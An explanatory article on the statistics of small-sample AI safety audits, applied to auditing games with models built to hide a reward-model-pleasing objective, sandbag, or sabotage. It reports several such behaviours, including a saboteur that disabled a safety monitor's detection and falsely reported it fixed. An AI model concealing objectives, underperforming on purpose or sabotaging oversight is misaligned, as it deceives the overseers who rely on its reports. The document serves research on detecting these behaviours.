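# How reliable are rates drawn from a few AI safety audits or red-team reviews?

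## What a rate from a few audits measures, and how to compute its uncertainty

AI safety audits and red-team reviews both check whether an AI system behaves as its developer claims. In an audit, people examine a system, or the company that built it, and check stated safety claims against evidence. The audit is independent if those people do not work for the developer. In a red-team review, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, for instance by looking for wordings that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers carry out both, and they often report a headline rate, which is a proportion, percentage or ratio quoted as the main result.

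Many of these rates rest on very few cases. An audit takes skilled people and access to material that the developer normally keeps private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who grant such access typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Ordinary tests of AI models have become smaller too. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), tests of specialised skills are expensive to write and often contain only tens to hundreds of questions. Statisticians developed methods for small counts in the 1920s and 1930s, but AI researchers seldom use them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

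### What the denominator counts

The word "audit" covers work of very different depth. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures a system's properties, a verification as any activity that confirms a specific claim, and an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives outsiders assurance. For the most capable systems, they advocate audits by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Anyone who counts audits therefore has to decide whether two days of testing through a public website counts the same as two months inside the company.

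A rate is the number of cases with a given outcome divided by the total number of cases. The trial unit is whatever counts as one case, such as a prompt, a run, a model, a team or a whole audit, and the choice of unit can greatly change the reported result. Suppose four outside teams test the same chatbot, and each makes 50 attempts to get a forbidden answer. Three teams get none and write favourable reviews. The fourth gets six and writes an unfavourable one. The developer can truthfully report that 3 of 4 reviews were favourable (75%) or that the chatbot refused in 194 of 200 attempts (97%), and a critic can truthfully report that the one model tested has a known fault.

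Attempts by one team share that team's skill, tools and ideas, so the 200 attempts behind the 97% are worth fewer than 200 independent trials, and the 97% is less well supported than a comparison of 200 with 4 suggests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate ordinary software, uses a simulation to show how large the error from ignoring this kind of dependence can be. Nominal 95% intervals that reflected only the variation between repeated runs contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for the choice of configuration, meaning the environments that the agent happens to meet, contained it 56% of the time. Those that allowed for the choice of scenario as well contained it 95% of the time.

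The headline figure in red-team results is usually the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the share of goals the testers reached, not the share of attacks that worked, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If a single try succeeds 1% of the time, the rate is 1% when testers make one try per goal, but 98% when they make 392 tries and count the goal as reached if any of them works, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that the paper criticises.

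Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the kinds of claim that a rate can support. "Three of four reviews were favourable" is descriptive, because it covers only those four reviews. "Reviews of this chatbot usually come out favourable" is inferential, because it uses the four to estimate a rate in a wider population. "The chatbot is safe" is evaluative, and it also assumes that a favourable review is a good indicator of safety. Confidence intervals help only with the inferential claim, and only after someone has specified the population. In the invented 3 of 4 example, the population might be further reviews of the same version by similar teams, reviews by more skilled teams, reviews of the developer's next model, or the experience of ordinary users. The four reviews are direct evidence about the first of these, but applying them to the others requires extra assumptions.

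Testers often use red teaming as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. One forbidden answer shows that the fault exists, so the finding needs no population or denominator.

### The binomial model

The standard model for counts of this kind is the binomial. Let *n* be the number of trials, *x* the number that came out favourable, and θ the unknown true rate. The probability of seeing exactly *x* favourable results is

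$$P(x) = \binom{n}{x}\,\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}.$$

Four reviews reveal little about the true rate of favourable reviews. If that rate is 90%, exactly 3 of 4 reviews are favourable in 29% of samples. If it is 50%, the same result occurs in 25% of samples. Observing 3 of 4 therefore gives almost no basis for preferring one rate to the other, even though a chatbot that passes 90% of its reviews is very different from one that passes half.

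The binomial model assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same chance of a favourable result. Independence means that, given the true rate, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of another. Teams that use the same published list of test prompts, or that read each other's drafts, violate this assumption. Four teams with different skills and access may not have the same chance of a favourable result. The count is still binomial if the teams are drawn at random from a large pool and each delivers a single verdict, but θ is then the average rate across the pool. In practice, developers and auditors choose each other, so the teams are not drawn at random.

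A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% applies to the method over many samples, not to the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. Many AI companies instead plot bars of one standard error on each side, which are narrower. According to Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does.

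### Four intervals for three out of four

Most published error bars on AI test results come from the normal approximation. It takes the observed rate, θ̂ = *x*/*n*, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

For 3 of 4, the standard error is 0.217 and the interval runs from 33% to 117%, although no rate can exceed 100%. This happens because the formula treats the observed rate as the centre of a symmetric bell curve, which can extend past 100%. With enough trials, the curve is narrow enough to stay within the possible range. With four trials, only 2 of 4 gives a sensible-looking interval. The interval for 1 of 4 extends below 0%. Results of 0 of 4 and 4 of 4 are worse still, because θ̂(1 − θ̂) is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so four favourable reviews out of four would give a rate of 100% with no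 uncertainty.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, starts from the same bell curve but computes the standard error differently. It runs through every candidate value of θ and keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at the candidate value and not at the observed one. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with *z* = 1.96, gives

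$$\frac{\hat\theta + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 3 of 4, this interval runs from 30% to 95%. Its centre is 63% rather than the observed 75%, and this shift towards one half keeps the interval between 0% and 100%.

The exact interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson after its authors of 1934, makes no use of a bell curve. It works from the binomial probabilities themselves. The lower limit is the value of θ at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which a result as low, or lower, has a probability of 2.5%:

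$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\theta_L^{k}(1-\theta_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\theta_U^{k}(1-\theta_U)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

When every trial goes the same way, one of the equations has no solution, and the limit on that side is 0% or 100%. For 3 of 4, the interval is 19% to 99%. The method's coverage, meaning how often its intervals contain the true value, is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Four trials have only five possible results, so the coverage cannot be exactly 95% for every true rate, and the method uses wider intervals to keep it from falling below that.

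A Bayesian calculation asks a different question, namely which values of θ are plausible given the data and a starting belief. If the starting belief treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), the updated belief, or posterior, is a Beta distribution:

$$\theta \mid x \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(1+x,\; 1+n-x).$$

With a uniform prior, three favourable reviews out of four give a Beta(4, 2) posterior, whose middle 95% runs from 28% to 95%. This range is a credible interval, which means that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it. Most people wrongly read confidence intervals the same way. The middle 95% of the uniform prior runs from 2.5% to 97.5%, so the four reviews raised the bottom of the range by about 26 points and barely moved the top.

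The limits of both the exact and Bayesian intervals are percentiles of Beta distributions. The exact interval takes its lower limit from Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and its upper limit from Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*), while the Bayesian interval takes both from Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1). The Bayesian lower limit is higher than the exact one because the first parameter is larger by one, and the Bayesian upper limit is lower because the second parameter is larger by one.

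With only five possible results, coverage is easy to work out by hand. For a given true rate, it is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain that rate. The last two columns below show this calculation for two true rates.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 4 | Coverage with 4 trials if the true rate is 50% | Coverage with 4 trials if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 33% to 117% | 87.5% | 34% |
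| Wilson | 30% to 95% | 87.5% | 95% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 19% to 99% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 28% to 95% | 100% | 95% |

When the true rate is 90%, the normal approximation's interval contains it in only 34% of samples, because all four reviews come out favourable in about 66% of samples and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%. The Wilson interval is also approximate. When the true rate is 50%, it contains that rate in 87.5% of samples. It narrowly misses after 4 of 4 favourable reviews, when its lower limit is 51%, and after 0 of 4, when its upper limit is 49%. Averaged over many possible true rates, Wilson intervals contain the true rate close to 95% of the time, but this isn't guaranteed at each rate.

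### When every review is favourable

Published safety results often include no unfavourable cases, which makes the exact calculation simple. The probability that all *n* reviews are favourable is θⁿ. Setting this to 2.5% and solving for θ gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/n), and the upper limit is 100%.

| Favourable reviews | Exact lower bound | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% | 21% |
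| 2 of 2 | 16% | 34% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% | 44% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% | 57% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 72% |

One favourable review is compatible with almost any true rate. Five out of five do not rule out a system that fails half its reviews, and at least 36 favourable reviews, with no unfavourable ones, are needed to raise the lower bound of the exact 95% interval above 90%. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when testers look for a fault and find none.

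The two columns differ most at the top, where it matters which one a writer quotes. Suppose the true rate is 20%. A single review then comes out favourable one time in five, and Wilson's lower bound of 21% is too high each time, so the coverage is 80%. The exact bound does not have this weakness, so the exact interval is the safer choice for claims that a rate is "at least" some value when they rest on a handful of cases.

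### How the methods perform in simulations

A hand calculation covers one sample size and one true rate at a time. Bowyer and colleagues ran a broader check on simulated data with known true rates. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They applied every interval method to every set at 100 nominal confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and measured coverage as the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Repeating the procedure with five different random seeds changed the coverage figures by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

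The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at all four sample sizes. They contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 trials, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The bootstrap, a popular method, redraws the observed results at random, with replacement, thousands of times and takes the spread of the recalculated rates as the uncertainty. If every result in a small sample is favourable, every redrawn sample is all favourable too, and the interval again has no width. Wilson intervals and the Beta posterior stayed close to 95% coverage at all four sizes. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, but the interval was wider than necessary, so the three researchers recommend Wilson or the Beta posterior.

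Their design favours the Bayesian method in one respect: they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that serves as the prior for the Beta posterior, so the prior was correct by construction. They also tested true rates drawn from distributions clustered near the bottom, middle or top of the range, and rates fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. A mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide when data were scarce, which is a tolerable fault in a safety claim, and the problem faded quickly as trials accumulated.

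In simulations where test questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. In simulations of the difference between two models, intervals from the normal approximation again had too little coverage in small samples, but Bayesian intervals did not.

Later work agrees on the ranking but finds the normal approximation even less reliable. Arawjo simulated pass-or-fail data with twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of one end of the scale. With 15 trials, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation and from the bootstrap each contained the true rate about 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals and 99% for exact intervals. The normal approximation's coverage fell to 17% at the worst combination of true rate and sample size, while Wilson's never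 dropped below 91%. Much of the gap between this 69% and the higher coverage reported by Bowyer and colleagues comes from the choice of true rates, since the approximation is worst near 0 and 100%, where safety results tend to lie. When Arawjo drew samples of 15 from real benchmark results, the normal approximation's coverage was 85%, still well below Wilson's 96%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for samples under 50. When the true rate was high, the normal approximation's coverage was often below 90% and in some cases near 60%. Even at true rates of 50% to 70%, it was often around 92.5%. Exact intervals always reached 95% coverage, and Wilson intervals came close.

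Researchers disagree about whether to use the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wasteful, and Arawjo also prefers Wilson's for samples of 10 to 100. But in Arawjo's simulations, exact intervals were only about 10% wider than Wilson's on average, a small increase for an interval with guaranteed coverage. For a result of 3 out of 4, the difference is larger (80 percentage points wide against 65), but both intervals are too wide to support much of a conclusion. The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, but many headline rates in AI safety come from fewer trials.

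### Errors that an interval leaves out

All of these methods account for only one source of error, the chance variation in a small sample. They assume that the sample represents the population, that each result is correct, and that the system does not change.

Selection can make published reviews unrepresentative of all reviews. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If a system's true rate of favourable reviews is 50%, a developer who commissions four and publishes the best one will have a favourable review to publish 94% of the time. An interval calculated from "1 of 1" doesn't account for the three unpublished reviews.

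Measurement is a separate problem, and more trials do not cure it. Someone has to decide whether each response counts as a failure, and that judge, human or machine, makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true failure rate, the rate that testers should expect to observe is

$$(\text{share of real failures caught}) \times \alpha \;+\; (\text{share of sound responses wrongly flagged}) \times (1-\alpha).$$

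They compare two systems that each fail half the time, using a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each. If the judge catches 90% of real failures in one system and wrongly flags 30% of its sound responses, the observed failure rate averages 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% in the other, the observed rate averages 46%. The systems are equally unsafe but appear 14 points apart. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong values. Whole audits have the same weakness when their verdicts depend on who conducts them. A single audit gives no information about inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

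AI systems also change after the audit. Developers retrain them, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate at the time of an audit may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose attaching to each finding the conditions under which it holds, and treating the finding as lapsed when those conditions no longer apply. If each of the four invented reviews tested a different version of the chatbot over a year, "3 of 4" combines one result from each version, and the version now in use may be the one that failed.

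## Three of four teams uncover a model's hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately builds a fault into an AI system to test whether auditors who do not know what the fault is can find it. Because the builders know the right answer, they can score each attempt. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran such a game with four teams and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Three of the four teams found the fault.

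### How the game worked

The fault concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. A second AI system, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Developers train the reward model to imitate human ratings, but it can make systematic mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. Anthropic's builders invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette.

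The builders trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on AI-generated documents that described the 52 mistakes as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five as a test. The model also exploited those five. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the documents' claim that each one earned a high score, so Anthropic concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. At first its answers readily revealed this objective to anyone who asked, so the builders trained it to hide the objective.

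The four teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what it was or how the builders had trained the model. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other bad behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and produce the full list of 52.

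The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its odd answers. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answers, which sometimes produced a remark about not mentioning reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into units, called features, that people can interpret more easily. The best-performing team gave the model a prompt about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. This led one researcher to the training documents about reward models within 90 minutes. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same prompt, found those documents equally well.

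All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes, and could then read the list or question the model about it. The fourth team failed, and was the only one that Anthropic had not allowed to see the training data.

### What "three of four" estimates

The exact interval for 3 of 4, 19% to 99%, assumes that all four teams worked under the same conditions, but only three had access to the training data. All three of those teams succeeded, which gives an exact interval of 29% to 100%. The one team without the data failed, which gives an interval of 0% to 97.5%. If access to the data decided the outcome, the 75% success rate reflects how Anthropic divided the teams, and the result would have been 2 of 4 if the company had withheld the data from two teams.

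The count cannot show whether access to the data decided the outcome. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, holds the totals fixed (three successes and one failure) and calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if access made no difference. The one failure would then be equally likely to fall on any of the four teams, so it would fall on the team without data one time in four (p = 0.25). No other result would have given a smaller p-value, so a game with three teams on one side and one on the other could not have reached the customary threshold of 0.05. Even if every team with data succeeds and every team without it fails, the test needs at least seven teams to reach that threshold, for example four with data and three without (p = 0.03).

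How the teams succeeded is better evidence than how many did. Anthropic calls access to the training data "crucial", and all three successful teams found their answer in documents that the fourth team could not see. It is still unclear how often other teams without the data would have succeeded by questioning the model alone.

All four teams examined the same model, so their results do not show how success varies between models, and adding more teams would not have changed that. This limitation is more serious because the three successful teams found the answer by the same route, and all three might have failed if the model's fault had not come from a compact set of documents. Anthropic acknowledges that auditors of real systems cannot expect a small part of the data to explain everything that is wrong. The game also included no sound model, and every team knew there was a fault to find,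 so it does not show how often the teams would report a hidden objective that did not exist. Later studies, such as *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), have included harmless models to measure this.

Anthropic claimed that an audit of this kind is feasible, not that audits succeed 75% of the time. One success is enough to establish feasibility. Anthropic presented the game as practice and as a testbed for techniques, called it "only one experiment with just four teams", and advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

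### A second model with the same objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model but did not repeat the game. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta has released openly, on the same documents with a simplified procedure. The resulting model again exploited mistakes that the researchers had held back from training and concealed its objective.

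They then tried two techniques that had worked on Anthropic's model. In the first, the researcher has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. In the second, the model continues a text that describes the assistant's strange behaviour in the third person. On the original model, the first technique had revealed information about reward models in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. On the new model, both rates were close to zero in 100 samples each.

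The first drop could easily be chance, because a technique that works 1.2% of the time gives no hits in 100 samples about 30% of the time. For a technique that works 11.4% of the time, that would happen less than once in 100,000 repetitions. So the success of at least one technique depended on the model it was used on, even though both models had the same objective and had learned it from the same documents. The replication did not test searching the training data, which is how the three human teams won. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the mistakes, but without running an auditing game they could not tell whether it would have helped a team.

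### Why human teams cannot supply many trials

Running more games with people would help, but each one needs either new people or a new model, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Auditors also vary in skill, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

Each team's audit takes many hours of work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team examined five models to decide which were sandbagging, or performing below their true ability in tests. In the main game, the team of three or four people had 160 person-hours and classified one model correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues state that they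 cannot estimate detection rates from one team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

Estimating a success rate near 75% to within ten percentage points takes about 72 independent teams. If each had the same 240 person-hours, the study would take more than 17,000 hours, or over eight years of full-time work for one person. The results would still apply only to the models those teams examined.

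### Automated auditors on the same model

In July 2025, Anthropic published results from AI agents that attempted the original game. Researchers can start an agent many times from the same state, with no memory of the answer. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and automatically combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

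The 13% is a success rate for single investigations, and the 42% is a rate for pooled groups of investigations. Pooling can raise the rate even if no single investigation improves. If runs were independent, at least one of four would reach the right answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten 75% of the time, although the pooled system must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic's thread on social media gave only the 42%, as the rate at which "our agent" wins, while the accompanying introduction explained both rates. Neither gave the number of runs, which affects how precise the rates are. A rate of 13% could come from 4 successes in 30 runs, with an exact interval of 4% to 31%, or from 13 in 100, with an interval of 7% to 21%.

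The agents could search the training data, so the fair comparison is with the three human teams that could too. If each team had a single agent's 13% chance of success, all three would succeed 0.2% of the time, so the human teams were almost certainly better than single agents. If each had the pooled system's 42% chance, all three would succeed 7% of the time, so three teams are too few to establish that people outperform the pooled system. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to score them, which may make both rates unrepresentative. It says the agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation.

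The agents were more useful for comparing tools. Anthropic found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to winning. This fits the explanation that the fourth human team failed because it lacked that access.

Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour of any kind. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, which gives an exact interval of 35% to 93% for its detection rate. People then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

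### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

The largest trial so far varies the models, which the 2025 game did not. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These include constant flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they built four models, combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. They implanted it through either documents that describe the behaviour, as in the 2025 game, or example conversations that display it. To train concealment, they used either supervised fine-tuning on answers with anything revealing removed, or KTO, which also penalises the revealing answers.

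An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 investigations. It ended each investigation with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them matched. The table gives the results for six of the 13 sets. The three most successful tools are scaffolded, meaning a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time for the agent.

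| Tools given to the agent | Success rate in 896 runs | 95% Wilson interval, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 32% to 39% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion (the model continues plain text) | 58.0% | 55% to 61% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling (the model writes the user's messages) | 53.2% | 50% to 56% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling (the tool supplies the start of the answer) | 51.6% | 48% to 55% |
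| Chat and summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% | 28% to 34% |
| Chat and honesty steering (altering the model's internal activity towards honesty) | 22.3% | 20% to 25% |

The table's intervals are narrow because each row has 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours, which the agent found at very different rates. With chat alone, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, the counts were 37 and 41. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found the others, the 896 runs would be equivalent to 14 independent trials. The chat-only result would then be about 5 of 14, with an exact interval of 13% to 65%. For a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the right interval lies somewhere between that one and the table's 32% to 39%. Even the wider interval assumes that the 14 behaviours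 are a fair sample, which is uncertain because the researchers chose them.

Training method matters about as much as the tools. Averaged over tool sets, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and concealment from supervised fine-tuning, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and concealment from KTO. With scaffolded text completion, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, but the best human team in 2025 had used them together with the training data, which the AuditBench agent didn't have.

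Results for a single model need more caution because they rest on only 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling. The difference between 1 and 8 has a p-value of 0.016 by Fisher's test, but the study contains 672 such comparisons (56 models times 12 added tools), and as many as ten of them could look that uneven by chance. The autoencoder result has some further support, because in those runs the autoencoders produced features about AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. The difference between 1 and 15 has a p-value below one in a million, so chance is an unlikely explanation even across 672 comparisons.

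Some of the KTO training data in the first version of AuditBench was faulty, which affected many results at once. Models trained on it sometimes invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found this in 2,240, all but five from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The chat-only success rate, first announced as about 37%, became 35.5%.

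### Whether the larger trials support the early figure

AuditBench neither confirms nor contradicts the 3-of-4 result, because it measures something different. The human teams had to explain one elaborate objective and list all 52 of its consequences, while the agent needed one correct guess out of ten about a simpler behaviour. The game also tested several teams on one model, whereas AuditBench tested, in effect, one auditor on many models. A stronger agent, or a team of people, could have quite different success rates on the same 56 models.

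The larger study makes it hard to treat any single percentage as the success rate of alignment audits. Its results range from 22% to 87% across the combinations of tools and training methods described above, and results for single behaviours differ by even more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the 2025 game as one in which three of four teams detected the hidden objective, but don't mention that the fourth team lacked the training data. Their own agent also lacked it, so the closest human comparison is the fourth team's result, 0 of 1.

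## One auditor tells three sabotaging models from two harmless ones

The four-team game that Anthropic ran in 2025 used a single faulty model. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues gave one auditor five models, three faulty and two harmless. They wanted to know how far to trust the audits that Anthropic runs before it releases a new Claude model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded, based partly on those audits, that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own.

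### Positive controls and two error rates

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, either the model has no harmful goal or the audit missed one. To learn how often audits miss faults, researchers include positive controls, which are systems their builders know to be faulty, like the model in the four-team game. Harmless models, or negative controls, show whether the audit also flags systems without faults.

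The detection rate, *q*₁, is the probability that the audit flags a faulty system. The false-alarm rate, *q*₀, is the probability that it flags a sound one. Medical researchers call *q*₁ the sensitivity of a test and 1 − *q*₀ its specificity. Neither rate means much alone, because an auditor who flags every model detects every saboteur, and one who flags none never raises a false alarm.

### Five versions of one model

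Treutlein and colleagues started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained on internal company knowledge so that it could recognise work on Anthropic's own code. They used this version as one of the two harmless models and trained it further to make the other, using documents derived from Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

To make the three sabotaging models, the researchers instructed the model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded its answers to coding requests and questions. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained new copies on what remained. The copies learned to sabotage without being told to. Two of them trained on answers from a model told to do subtle damage, and the third on answers from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the two subtle models also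 trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after observing severe safety violations there.

All three were overt saboteurs, meaning that their training did not teach them to evade an audit. Even the subtle instructions had produced some openly destructive examples. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, changed the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. The saboteurs did most of their damage in work for Anthropic and in similar coding tasks. On most other tests, they looked much like the harmless models.

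### Two hours with the transcripts

Anthropic's internal version of the automated auditor Petri first tested all five models, with the same settings as in a real pre-release audit. It generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, each giving the agent a scenario to try. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, then had two hours to study the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

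Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic at more than 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the harmless ones. He also noted some warning signs in the harmless models that he would have followed up in a real audit.

Using Bowman as the auditor made the test realistic, since he plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. But the audit was not independent, because he works for the developer, is an author of the experiment, and was the lead author of the pilot risk report that relied on such audits.

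On its own, the automated agent found only the most destructive saboteur. It scored and summarised almost all the incriminating transcripts from the other two correctly, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, barely different from that of a model with no such transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful.

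### What five verdicts show about the rates

Each model counts as one trial. The 2,100 transcripts gave Bowman more to read about each model, but he delivered only five verdicts, so they do not narrow the intervals for his two rates.

| Auditor | Saboteurs flagged | Exact 95% interval for the detection rate | Harmless models flagged | Exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
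| Bowman, using the agent's transcripts | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Automated agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |

A false-alarm rate below 84% is the same as a rate of correct clearance above 16%.

These intervals assume independent trials, but the three saboteurs were trained from the same starting model on sabotaged answers to the same collection of internal coding requests. An auditor who catches one is more likely to catch the others, so the three provide less information than three independent trials would. The experiment also had only one human auditor, so it can't show how much results vary between auditors.

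The number of false alarms depends on how likely sabotage must seem before a model is flagged. Bowman cleared the two harmless models in that he thought each was more likely harmless than not. A company that held back every model he gave, say, at least a 10% chance of being a saboteur might have held back one or both.

The chance of guessing the same result depends on what the guesser knows. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would sort all five correctly one time in 32 (3%). Someone who knew that exactly three were sabotaging would be right one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three models from five. Bowman's stated probabilities suggest an auditor who didn't know the number. An auditor who knew it, and was more than 97% sure of each of three models, should have given the other two less than 9% between them, and "less than 50%" would be an odd way to describe that.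 This inference is weak, because people's stated probabilities aren't always consistent.

Guessing does not plausibly explain the correct verdicts, because Bowman found several transcripts of open sabotage for every saboteur and could not substantiate a clear pattern in either harmless model. Those transcripts are much stronger evidence about the five models than the count of correct verdicts. But the estimate for the next model has to rest on that count, and five verdicts are very few for that purpose.

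The evidence for keeping a person in the audit is similar. Bowman caught two saboteurs that the agent missed, but if each difference had been equally likely to favour him or the agent, both would have favoured him a quarter of the time. The stronger reason to think he had an advantage is that Treutlein and colleagues could see how the agent lost the evidence.

### What a passed audit is worth

With estimates of the two rates, it is possible to calculate how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. A saboteur passes the audit with probability 1 − *q*₁, and a harmless model passes with probability 1 − *q*₀. By Bayes' theorem,

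$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds, before the audit, that the model is a saboteur. The second is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a saboteur passes divided by the probability that a harmless model passes. A pass gives no information if this ratio is 1, and shows that the model is harmless if the ratio is 0, because then no saboteur ever passes.

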